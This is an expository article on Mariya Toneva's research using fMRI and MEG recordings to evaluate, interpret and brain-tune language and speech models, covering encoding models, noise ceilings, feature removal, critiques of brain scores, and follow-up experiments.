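# Mariya Toneva's research on using brain recordings to interpret and improve AI models

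## Toneva's agenda and how models are compared with brains

Mariya Toneva is a computer scientist who compares AI language models with recordings of human brain activity. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain* (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University and then held a fellowship at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute. Since September 2022 she has worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, where she leads the Bridging AI and Neuroscience group.

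Most of her experiments share one set-up. People read or listen to a story while a scanner records their brain activity. The researchers feed the same story to a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text or speech. They save the model's representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally for each word or passage, and measure how well those numbers predict the recordings. Toneva calls the result brain alignment, and many colleagues call it a brain score. This is different from AI alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

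In *Data-Driven Transfer of Insight Between Brains and AI Systems*, a talk from the last year of her doctorate, Toneva (2021) named two goals for this work: AI systems that generalise better, and a better mechanistic understanding of human cognition. Earlier brain research had contributed to convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, and to experience replay, in which a system learns again from stored past episodes. But those findings took years to consolidate and longer to reach AI. They also came from invasive experiments on animals, which can't be used to study language because no animal has it. Toneva instead proposes connecting recordings of people directly to language models, without waiting for neuroscientists to agree on a theory.

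In ELLIS's *Spotlight on Mariya Toneva* (2025), Toneva promised new approaches to the "training, evaluation, and interpretability" of large language models, and her research divides along those lines. For evaluation, she uses the brain as a reference for what understanding looks like. For interpretability, she uses brain alignment to find out what a model represents. For training, she uses brain recordings as data, a method she calls brain-tuning. The work is also meant to benefit neuroscience. In a talk abstract, *Improving Large Language Models as Model Organisms of Language*, Toneva (2026) proposed that researchers use language models as they use mice or flies, because language has no animal model.

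### Why use the brain as a yardstick

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, called the human brain "the only processing system we have that does understand language". MPI-SWS's *News 2025* (2025) described Toneva's current project with nearly the same premise, calling the brain "the only system we trust to truly understand complex language". The later wording is more careful because it concerns what researchers are entitled to trust.

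The alternative to brain recordings is ordinary language tests, which Toneva and Wehbe thought had some use. A test can show whether a model's representations contain a word's part of speech, or whether the model picks the verb form that fits the subject. But someone must first define the right answer, which is hard for high-level meaning, such as what a chapter has established about a character by its end. A reader's brain represents that kind of information during reading, even if no one has been able to write a test for it.

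A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models for deeper understanding improves brain alignment*, asked whether models trained to extract key information from long texts had learned to understand the texts or had picked up a heuristic that solves the task. The task score alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so they used brain recordings as additional evidence.

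The argument requires that the brain understands language and that its activity reflects this understanding, but not that the brain is the only system that understands language. One weakness is that brain activity also reflects the shapes of letters on a screen, the sounds of speech, and changes in attention. A model could predict any of these without matching anything one would call comprehension.

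To guard against this, Toneva and Wehbe relied on what earlier experiments had shown about brain regions. Some regions respond consistently across listeners to both disconnected words and connected passages, while others do so only for connected passages. If a model's representation predicts activity in the second group, that is evidence that the representation contains information spanning several words. They compared the method to a demultiplexer, a device that splits one mixed signal into separate outputs. A known problem with this inference is that a single region can take part in several mental processes. They therefore interpreted results only for regions with a well-studied function, or where they could show within the same experiment that a known process accounted for the same activity.

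### BrainAlign

In September 2025 Toneva won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, worth nearly 1.5 million euros over five years for a project called BrainAlign. According to MPI-SWS, language models still have trouble understanding human intent, and most of their progress has come from increases in size that require unrealistic amounts of data, computing power and energy. As an alternative, BrainAlign is meant to produce models whose internal processing closely reflects brain recordings of people reading and listening to large amounts of everyday language. It targets long-range understanding, which a reader needs to connect the end of a novel with its beginning.

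Job advertisements for the September 2026 application round describe a planned team of three postdocs and two doctoral students. MPI-SWS's *NeuroAI position* (2026) is for someone who can combine brain scans from different datasets, participants and types of experiment, then train models on the pooled data. MPI-SWS's *NLP & Behavioral Evaluation / Long-Range Language Understanding* (2026) is for someone who will build a game-like online platform where readers answer questions about whole books. Their answers would be used to create a test for both people and models, and controlled experiments would then determine which language abilities brain alignment improves. According to the advertisement, existing evaluations rely instead on short excerpts or on synthetic retrieval tasks, where a model has to find a particular item in a long input.

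The program began with doubts about behavioural tests, but it now plans to build a very large one. This seems hard to avoid, because if researchers train a model to predict brain activity, a better brain score shows that the training worked, and they need separate evidence that the model understands more.

### From a story to a prediction

Toneva's work uses two kinds of brain recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates this activity to within two or three millimetres but produces only about one image every two seconds. Each image consists of voxels, which represent small cubes of brain tissue. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the skull up to a thousand times a second, but it can locate their source only to within several centimetres.

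Toneva and Wehbe used fMRI data from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* one word at a time, at half a second per word. Because four words appeared during each fMRI image, the researchers used MEG recordings of three other readers to study single words. The chapter has 5,176 words and yielded about 45 minutes of fMRI data per person, with 25,000 to 31,000 voxels from the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

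The researchers passed the same words through the model and took the representation from one of its layers, the successive stages of processing. BERT, one of the four models they studied, has twelve main layers, each of which produces 768 numbers per word. They could also vary the model's context by choosing how many preceding words to supply.

The words appeared faster than the brain signal could track, so they next averaged the representations of the words shown during each two-second brain image. Blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after the event that caused it, so they predicted each image from the joined averages of the four images before it, which cover about eight seconds. For BERT, that makes 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers.

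The encoding model predicts the activity of one voxel by multiplying each of those numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Each voxel has its own set of 3,072 weights, but 45 minutes of scanning yields only about 1,300 images to fit them to. With more weights than images, ordinary regression can reproduce the recordings perfectly, including their noise, and then predict poorly on the next page of the story.

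Ridge regression deals with this by charging a price for large weights. It picks the weights w that minimise

‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the voxel's recorded activity and Z holds the model's numbers for every image. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the price, and λ sets how high it is. With λ at zero the method is ordinary regression; a larger λ shrinks the weights, so that a chance coincidence in the data has less influence.

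Toneva and Wehbe used cross-validation. They split the recording into four parts, fitted the weights on three and predicted the fourth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test. To choose λ for each voxel, they ran a further ten-way split within the training data. The test data therefore affected neither the weights nor the choice of λ.

The method differs slightly for speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from a podcast, 6.4 hours in all. They fed the speech model audio in 16-second windows, each starting a tenth of a second after the last. They then downsampled the output to the scanner's sampling rate and allowed for a blood response spread over ten seconds. Finally, they too fitted a ridge regression for each voxel.

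### From a prediction to a score

Moussa and colleagues scored each voxel with the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity on held-out data, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 2019 study, participants read the chapter only once, so there were no repeats to average and the data were noisy. Toneva and Wehbe instead took a 40-second stretch of recording and checked whether the matching prediction was closer to it than a randomly chosen one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, while an unrelated prediction has a correlation of about 0, so the two papers' scores can't be compared directly.

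A raw correlation is also hard to read by itself, because some of what a scanner records has nothing to do with the story. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could reach given that noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, define it as the correlation between the noise-free response and the recorded one. For a long, single recording it comes to

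NC = √(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance))

If a voxel has three times as much noise variance as signal variance, the ceiling is √(1/4) = 0.5, so even a perfect model would score 0.5 there.

Nobody can observe the noise-free response, so researchers estimate the ceiling by presenting the same material more than once and checking how well the recordings agree. Moussa and colleagues did this with stories that a participant had heard repeatedly. They kept only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, and defined the normalised brain alignment of a region as

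B = (1/N) × Σ (ρᵥ / NCᵥ)

where N is the number of voxels in the region, ρᵥ is the correlation for voxel v and NCᵥ is its noise ceiling. In words: divide each voxel's correlation by its ceiling, then take the average.

For example, a hypothetical region might have three voxels with correlations of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, each with a noise ceiling of 0.5. Dividing each correlation by its noise ceiling gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and B is 0.30.

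The normalised score of 0.30 is accurate only if the ceiling of 0.5 is. Maier and colleagues found that common estimators tend to underestimate the ceiling when responses differ between presentations for reasons other than noise, for example because a story is familiar the second time. This makes the normalised score too high. They list Moussa and colleagues among the users of the split-half method, which compares the average of half the repeats with the average of the other half, then corrects for each average using only half the data. The method underestimates the ceiling less as the number of repeats grows. Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on responses to pictures and a television episode, so the size of the problem for spoken stories is still unknown. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised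 one, which would be 0.15 to 0.30 for the invented region.

They also warn that people often leave out a square root. Agreement between repeats gives the share of a voxel's variance that a model could explain, and the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of that share. Moussa and colleagues describe their ceiling as the amount of explainable variance, yet they divide a correlation by it. If the 0.5 in the example were a share of variance, the right divisor would be about 0.71 and B would drop to 0.21. Such mistakes matter less when comparing two versions of a model on the same voxels, since both versions get the same divisors. Toneva's group mostly uses B for comparisons of this kind.

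### What a score of 0.30 means

If the ceilings are right, a B of 0.30 means that weighted sums of the model's numbers reach, on average, 30 percent of the highest correlation that the noise permits in that region. This doesn't mean the model explains 30 percent of the region's activity, because explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation. In the three invented voxels, the model explains 16, 9 and 4 percent of the explainable variance, an average of just under 10 percent.

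The score also doesn't describe the representation as a whole. Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, reports that 1 to 3 percent of the original number of dimensions was enough to recover the full linear prediction of brain activity, across three datasets of people listening to language. For a layer of 768 numbers, that would be about 8 to 23 dimensions. These differed from the directions in which the representations varied most. A small part of what a model computes can therefore account for its entire score, and the rest may resemble nothing in the brain.

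The hardest step is inferring a mechanism from successful prediction. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that brain alignment can narrow down the hypotheses about how the brain processes language but can't identify the mechanism by itself. Murphy was responding to neuroscientists who had moved from alignment scores to talking about "shared computational principles", and seems right on this point, because many different mechanisms could produce the activity that a weighted sum predicts in a voxel. Toneva doesn't dispute this, and writes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) that brain scores are useful but can mislead, and that researchers need to alter a model's internals to learn where its score comes from.

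## What brain recordings reveal about a language model, and what they can hide

Toneva and Wehbe began their 2019 study by testing their method on a question whose answer they already knew. They measured how much the single-word representations of ELMo, an early language model, shared with two simple facts about each word: its number of letters and its part of speech. For each fact, they predicted MEG recordings from the representations alone, from the fact alone, and from both together, then added the first two accuracies and subtracted the third. The overlap with word length appeared about 100 milliseconds after a word came on screen, over the visual cortex at the back of the head. The overlap with part of speech appeared at around 200 milliseconds, near the front. Both results fit earlier experiments on when and where the brain processes this information, so the method had detected two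 kinds of information that ELMo's representations almost certainly contained.

### Sorting layers by brain region

They then used the fMRI recordings to study context. Besides ELMo, they tested BERT, Transformer-XL (built to carry information across long texts) and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which roughly averages the words it receives. For each model, they compared a representation of the latest word with a representation of the latest ten words.

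The single-word representations mostly predicted activity in regions that respond even to disconnected words. The ten-word representations from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted activity in those regions and in parts of the regions that respond only to connected passages. The Universal Sentence Encoder's ten-word representation predicted much less activity in either group, which makes sense because the model combines words crudely and doesn't represent the most recent word separately.

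With more than 15 words of context, the middle layers predicted brain activity best in all three models that have several layers. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew. Toneva and Wehbe changed one thing at a time within a single network rather than ranking the models against each other, because different networks may organise the same information differently.

In the last part of the study, Toneva and Wehbe altered BERT's attention, a set of learned weights in each layer that determine how much each word's representation takes from every other word. They made these weights equal in one layer at a time, so that each word in a ten-word passage would contribute a tenth. To their surprise, this improved brain prediction in the first six layers, for contexts of up to 25 words. It made prediction worse in the deeper layers, except the last.

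They then gave the altered models 13 grammar tests, most of which required choosing the verb form that fits the subject. Three altered models together accounted for significantly higher scores than the original BERT on 8 of the 13 tests. The version with a flattened layer 1 scored higher on two, the layer 2 version on two others, and the layer 6 version on the remaining four. The layer 2 version also scored lower than the original on one type of relative clause, at 0.72 compared with 0.79.

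The layer 5 result is a bigger problem for the idea that better brain alignment brings better grammar. Layer 5 was among the layers where flattening improved brain prediction, but in the supplementary results, the model with layer 5 flattened scored below the original on 11 of the 13 grammar tests. Flattening layer 11 hurt brain prediction most, and that model did no better than the original on 12 of the tests. The two changes had opposite effects on brain prediction but similar effects on grammar, so the experiment is weak evidence for a link between the two.

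### Training on summaries of books

In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022), the published version of their study of shortcuts, Aw and Toneva compared each of four models designed for long inputs with a version trained further on BookSum, a collection of book chapters averaging more than 5,000 words, paired with human-written summaries of about 500 words. The brain data came from the same eight readers of *Harry Potter*, a series not included in BookSum.

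All four models predicted brain activity better after the training. The improvement appeared with 20 to 1,000 words of context but not with one to five, which suggests that the models had become better at using context, not just at representing single words. Alignment peaked at around 500 words of context, compared with about 50 for the models in the 2019 study.

Better word prediction can't explain the general gain in brain alignment, because only one of the four models improved at predicting missing words in the chapter, while one stayed about the same and two got worse. Training a model to summarise wasn't enough by itself either, since a version of one model trained to summarise news articles aligned with the brain barely better than the original. The gains were also larger for brain images recorded when characters appeared in the text than for those linked to emotions or movements.

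Aw and Toneva concluded that the models had developed a deeper understanding of narrative, but a model could also pass this test by using a shortcut. It might learn to track names closely because names matter in summaries, and this could improve brain prediction when names appear, whether or not the model understood what the characters were doing. The brain score shows that training added something that readers' brains also represent, but it doesn't identify what was added.

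Brain recordings can also suggest what a model lacks. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to propose descriptions of the story passages where predictions of brain activity failed. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on data about these themes improved its brain alignment, although all the recordings were made using narrative stories.

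### Removing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out more directly where a score comes from by removing one kind of information and measuring how much the score drops. Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe did this in a 2022 paper to study the meaning that words have only in combination. They removed the contribution of individual words from a model's representations, and the remainder still predicted fMRI activity in regions that researchers associate with word meaning. They could not detect this combined meaning in MEG recordings.

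Suppose the feature is the number of letters in a word. The researchers first fit a regression that predicts each number in the model's representation from the letter count. If one of those numbers tends to rise by 0.1 with every letter, they subtract 0.8 from it for an eight-letter word. They do this for the whole representation, fit a new encoding model to what remains, and calculate the percentage of brain alignment lost:

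R = 100 × (B before − B after) / B before

If B falls from 0.30 to 0.18, R is 100 × 0.12 / 0.30, or 40 percent. The subtraction removes only linear traces of the feature, which is enough because the encoding model is also linear and couldn't have used nonlinear ones.

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, applied feature removal to BERT, using brain recordings of 18 people who listened to a story. They removed six properties, one at a time: sentence length, the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, the sequence of its main phrases, the tense of its main verb, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular or plural. To check that the removal worked, they trained a classifier to predict each property from BERT's representation. In layer 7, its accuracy on singular and plural subjects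 fell from 96 percent to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

Removing any one of the six properties lowered brain alignment significantly, while removing a set of random labels didn't. The two grammatical properties, tree depth and main phrases, also helped explain why the middle layers score highest. The more of this information a layer lost, the more its brain alignment tended to fall, with a correlation of about 0.45 across layers. For the other four properties, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.26. GPT-2 gave similar results.

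Removal also takes out anything that correlates with the chosen property. In this story, plural subjects and plural objects often occurred together, so removing one removed part of the other. Adding up the R values of several features would therefore count some information twice. Substantial alignment remained after the researchers had removed all six properties, so much of BERT's score came from something else.

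### Why text models predict the auditory cortex

Models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, even though they have never processed a sound. This is hard to reconcile with a common interpretation of brain scores. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, wrote that if an encoding model accurately predicts responses to new material, "that model must use similar representations to the brain".

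Toneva explains in her 2026 essay that words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. Because the model tracks the letters and the auditory cortex tracks the sounds, the model can predict activity in the auditory cortex. She writes that this ability vanished when her group removed the model's information about word length.

The essay doesn't name the paper, but the experiment closely matches one by Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They used recordings of six people who read and listened to the same stories, and tested three text models and two speech models. They state their results slightly more cautiously than the essay does, attributing the text models' alignment with the auditory cortex "almost exclusively" to simple textual features, including the numbers of letters and words and variation in word length.

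The size of the loss depended heavily on the brain region:

| Model | Feature removed | Brain region | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text) | Number of letters | Early visual, while reading | 80–100% |
| BERT (text) | Number of letters | Later language regions | 0–20% |
| BERT (text) | Pairs of adjacent speech sounds | Later language regions | 20–40% |
| Wav2Vec2.0 (speech) | Phonological features | Later language regions, while listening | 80–100% |

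After Oota and colleagues removed simple features of sound and text, the text models kept most of their alignment with the later language regions, which researchers associate with meaning. The speech models' alignment with those regions fell to chance, even when the models received 64 seconds of audio instead of two. The title's conclusion that speech models lack brain-relevant semantics follows from this result.

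It is unlikely that the speech models lost all their alignment because removing sound features also removed meaning, even though the two are correlated. The text models kept most of their alignment with the same regions after low-level features were removed. A stronger objection is that the speech and text models also differed in their training data and objectives. In the early auditory cortex, by contrast, the speech models kept considerable alignment after every removal, and nobody knows which features account for it.

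### Which words matter for the score

Feature removal tests only features that a researcher has thought of. Input attribution instead estimates how much each word in the text contributed to a prediction. Toneva's group used it in a dispute over whether language models resemble the brain because both predict upcoming words.

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, had already found evidence that this is not the full explanation. They trained a model on the story that participants read, which improved both its word prediction and its brain alignment. They then scrambled the word order, which makes the next word harder to predict but keeps what the model has learned about individual words. Comparing the versions, they concluded that neither word prediction nor word-level knowledge fully explained the improved alignment.

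Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, compared which words most influence each of the two kinds of prediction in five models with one to two billion parameters. Their main method, integrated gradients, moves the input step by step from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up each word's effect on the prediction error. For each kind of prediction, they then selected the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total effect.

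Overlap here is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has six words and they share two, the overlap is 2/10, or 0.2. For the words behind the top 10 percent of attribution or less, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2, though still above chance. Next-word prediction relied mainly on grammatical cues and on words at the very beginning and end of the passage. Brain prediction relied more on meaning and on story elements such as characters, and it drew on a broader stretch of recent text.

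The comparison isn't quite even, because a brain image reflects several seconds of reading while next-word prediction concerns a single word. Proietti and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter brain windows and found the same main pattern. Both tasks used the same frozen representations, which the models had learned by predicting words. So next-word training may well produce the information that predicts brain activity, even if predicting the next word uses a different part of those representations.

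### The case against brain scores

Outside critics have found confounds even simpler than word length. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed recordings that earlier researchers had used as evidence that language models resemble the brain. On an fMRI dataset of people reading short passages, sentence length, position and static word embeddings explained most of the trained models' scores. A static embedding represents a word by the same list of numbers in every context. Representations of word sense and sentence structure, which are of more interest here, added only a little.

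In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) describe another problem, with how some researchers test their encoding models. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so consecutive images look alike. If researchers shuffle the images before splitting them into training and test sets, many test images will have a near-copy in the training set. An encoding model can then score well by using information about when each image was taken, without any information about language.

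The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) and agreed that this error undermined two central results of an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues. That paper had reported that GPT-style models predict the brain better than BERT-style models, and that better next-word predictors also predict the brain better. Both effects effectively disappeared from those datasets when Hadidi and colleagues kept neighbouring images together. They also found that position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones.

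Nastase worried that readers would apply the criticism to the whole field. He checked a selection of papers and found that most, including Toneva's 2022 paper with Mitchell and Wehbe, didn't shuffle their data. He also pointed out that other researchers had found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in larger datasets, including one with fMRI recordings of 100 people.

Toneva's *Harry Potter* studies seem fairly safe from parts of this critique. Aw and Toneva tested on whole scanner runs kept out of training, and dropped ten images from the ends of each test run. Word rate can't explain the results because every word stayed on screen for half a second. Sentence length and position could still contribute. Sentence length was one of the six properties that Oota, Gupta and Toneva removed from BERT, and it accounted for some of the alignment, though far from all of it.

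Another objection is that larger models score higher because they give the regression more numbers to work with. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and with this control the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with the brain remain when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. Both findings can be right, because size may inflate the differences between models without producing all of the alignment.

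*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) raises an objection that better statistics won't settle. Researchers comparing vision models with the brain could check the models' layers against a known sequence of stages in the visual system. Language researchers have no agreed sequence of this kind, so they have no standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial match. This is a serious difficulty for Toneva's approach, which works best in brain regions that researchers already understand.

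### Models as organisms

Toneva largely accepts the problem. She writes that her group caught the word-length confound only because neuroscientists already knew the auditory cortex fairly well, and that similar correlations could mislead researchers in less familiar regions. She therefore argues that pretrained models shouldn't count as finished computational models of the brain. A traditional computational model starts with a hypothesis about a mechanism, which its designers build in. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a pretrained language model, so researchers have to find and alter them, as they would in a mouse or a fly, before they can ask which ones matter for the brain. Where a model fits the brain too poorly to be useful, she proposes brain-tuning it.

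Toneva uses brain recordings to explain models, and also uses models to explain the brain. This would be circular if researchers assigned a function to a brain region because a model predicted its activity, and then used that region to interpret the next model. In 2019, she and Wehbe partly addressed this problem by limiting which regions they would interpret, to guard against what neuroscientists call reverse inference. Within those limits, the interpretation rests on evidence from outside the model.

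Feature removal offers another check, because a classifier can confirm without any brain data that the information is gone. But researchers still have to name the feature first, and the brain alignment that remained in BERT and the speech models after removal shows how much can be left unnamed.

Biologists expect findings in mice to carry over to people partly because the two species share ancestors. A language model has no such connection to the brain, which also weakens the comparison with mice. Evidence for a similarity therefore has to come from experiments, and brain scores alone can't provide it. If altering a model suggests that an unfamiliar brain region tracks some feature, researchers could write new sentences that vary this feature while holding word length, position and other likely confounds constant, then scan new readers to see whether the region responds.

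## Training models on brain recordings

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) trained BERT further on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter. The altered model predicted brain activity better, even for readers whose recordings were not used in training, and its scores on a standard set of language tests hardly changed.

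### How brain-tuning works

Brain-tuning changes the language model itself, unlike fitting an encoding model. Moussa and colleagues, who introduced the term, brain-tuned three speech models: Wav2Vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, which is the half that processes incoming audio. Each has about 90 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The eight listeners had heard 27 podcast stories, of which the researchers used 24 for training, two for deciding when to stop training and one for testing.

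At each step, the model receives 16 seconds of audio and produces a long series of representations, one for each brief slice of sound. A pooling layer averages them into a single list of 768 numbers, ō. A linear layer called the prediction head then multiplies this list by its weights W to predict the activity of tens of thousands of voxels. The training minimises the squared error

L = ‖y − Wō‖²

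where y is the recorded activity. If a voxel's recorded value is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.5, that voxel adds 0.09 to L. The training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect L, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It does this for the prediction head and also for the model's twelve main layers. Only the first stage, which extracts basic features from the sound wave, stays fixed.

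Moussa and colleagues repeated this for each listener, producing eight versions of each model. They then fitted a new encoding model to each version to measure its brain alignment.

### What the controls rule out

A model could improve after this training for reasons unrelated to the brain. Moussa and colleagues therefore trained comparison models with the brain recordings replaced or scrambled.

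| Training target | Explanation under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings paired with the wrong audio | Any training on fMRI data helps | Brain alignment and task scores fell |
| The story audio alone, with the model's original training objective | More audio helps | Task scores stayed about the same |
| Representations from Whisper Medium, a speech model with 800 million parameters | Any rich representation of speech helps | Brain alignment fell; task scores stayed level or rose |
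| Representations from the text models GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B | Information from written language helps as much | Scores rose on two tasks, with Llama 2 slightly ahead of brain-tuning |

For the first control, the researchers shuffled the recordings in blocks, which preserved the signal within each block but broke its connection to the words. This made the models worse, so the benefit of brain-tuning must depend on the match between the brain activity and the story.

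The last control, which they ran only on Wav2Vec2.0, is less favourable to brain-tuning. On the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, training the model on Llama 2's representations worked slightly better than training it on brain recordings, and it requires no brain scans. Brain recordings therefore give a small speech model useful information, but a text model can supply much of the same benefit.

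### What improved

Brain-tuning raised alignment with the later language regions by about 30 percent for Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, enough to raise a B from 0.30 to 0.39. Whisper didn't gain significantly there, and none of the three models gained in the primary auditory regions. For all three, alignment with the later language regions became less dependent on low-level sound features, a dependence that Oota and colleagues had found to be a weakness of speech models. Brain-tuning therefore seems to have changed what Whisper's score was based on, even though the score stayed about the same.

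Moussa and colleagues then tested the models on six downstream tasks, using data that had no connection to the brain recordings:

- transcribing speech (Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT only)
- detecting which of 39 speech sounds occur in a clip
- recognising one of 35 spoken command words
- choosing the action that a spoken request calls for
- classifying sentences into three phonetic types
- recognising the speaker's emotion

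Scores improved on every task except emotion recognition, where one model did slightly better and two did slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues considered emotion recognition the least semantic task, because tone of voice reveals so much about emotion. They show the size of the gains only in charts.

Moussa and colleagues interpret the gains as better semantic understanding, but the two largest were in detecting speech sounds and classifying sentence types. The sentence types come from a phonetics dataset, in which some sentences were written to bring out dialects and others to pack many sounds into few words. Moussa and colleagues count both tasks as semantic partly because training on text models also improved performance on them, but this evidence is rather indirect. The task of choosing an action is a better test of meaning, since a model has to connect "Wake me up at eight o'clock" with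 setting an alarm.

They also compared the distances between representations of about 2,000 words and those of words similar in sound or meaning. In speech models, "divine" is usually closer to "divide", which sounds similar, than to "god", which is related in meaning. This bias towards sound weakened in the late layers of the brain-tuned Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT.

### Follow-up experiments

In the original speech models, the layers just above the middle predict the later language regions best, and the last layers do about as badly as the first. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, found that after brain-tuning, the late layers became the best at predicting these regions and at detecting speech sounds, while the early layers remained best at representing the sound spectrum. This order resembles the brain's progression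 from sound to meaning, but it partly results from the training method. The prediction head is attached to the model's final output and mostly predicts voxels in later language regions, so training pushes the late layers to predict those regions. The brain-tuned models recognized single command words about as well as the original models, although the first paper had reported a gain.

Outside Toneva's laboratory, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Columbia University tuned the speech model WavLM on brain recordings (*BrainWavLM*, 2025). They tuned it separately for each of three people, using 18 to 20 hours of stories per person. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of corrections to them. Brain prediction improved by 12.5 percent on average, compared with 11.1 percent when they trained WavLM on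 representations from the text model LLaMA instead. With only three people, this difference is weak evidence that brain recordings contain something LLaMA lacks. Both kinds of training also strengthened information about word meaning by similar amounts in the last layer tested.

Vattikonda and colleagues also found a likely reason why brain-tuning brings little improvement in the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex has fewer than 3,000 voxels in their data, compared with roughly 80,000 or more in the rest of the cortex, so it has little influence on the total error. When they tuned on the auditory cortex alone, the improvement there rose from 4 to 5.5 percent. Their work supports the claims about brain alignment and word meaning, but it uses the same public collection of recordings as the original study and doesn't test the gains on downstream tasks.

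Both groups had tuned each model to one person. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single model on three listeners with about 16 hours of recordings each. They mapped everyone's scans onto a common brain surface so the three could share one prediction head. For five people left out of the training, the tuned model needed about a fifth of the scan data to match the original model's best alignment. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much. Among the three training participants, alignment rose by up to 50 percent when the researchers used all the data. Alignment also improved for 16 people in another dataset who had listened to a different story.

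This could save neuroscientists a lot of scanner time. The benefit to AI is less clear, because Moussa and Toneva tested only the same two downstream tasks, on speech sounds and sentence types. With enough data, the brain-tuned model matched one trained on Llama 2's representations.

Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, extended the method to a model that processes both audio and video. They tuned it on recordings of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*, and targeted the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in perceiving social interaction. The signal there was so noisy that they had to lower their usual threshold for reliable voxels, and even then only 100 to 700 voxels per person qualified. The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed every clip from *Friends*. The models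 did not get better at judging sentiment or emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera, so the benefit seems limited to material similar to what they were tuned on.

The most recent of these projects, *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026), aims to predict brain activity itself. It combines a brain-tuned speech model with a component that learns which moments of speech matter for each brain region. Moussa and Toneva trained it on recordings from six people watching *Friends*, then predicted the average responses of groups of listeners drawn from 324 new people. RABBiT outperformed TRIBEv2, a model about 80 times larger. Without brain-tuning, RABBiT's accuracy fell to about 60 percent of the full model's. Five minutes of scans from a new person were enough to improve the predictions for that person. These are strong results for neuroscience, but they don't show that the speech model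 understands language any better.

### A model trained away from the brain

If brain alignment matters for language ability, removing it should impair that ability. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by building brain-misaligned models, which predict brain activity poorly but still predict words well. "Misaligned" here does not have its AI safety meaning. They used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with fMRI recordings of the eight *Harry Potter* readers and of six people who read stories from the Moth podcast.

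Each model had one prediction head for words and another for voxels. The total loss was

L = 0.1 × L(words) + 10 × L(brain)

with a gradient reversal layer between the model and the brain head. The brain head learns to predict the recordings as usual. But the reversal layer flips the sign of the correction that passes back into the model, so the model's weights change in whatever direction makes the head's predictions worse. Over many steps, this strips out information that the head could have used. The word loss is there to keep word prediction intact.

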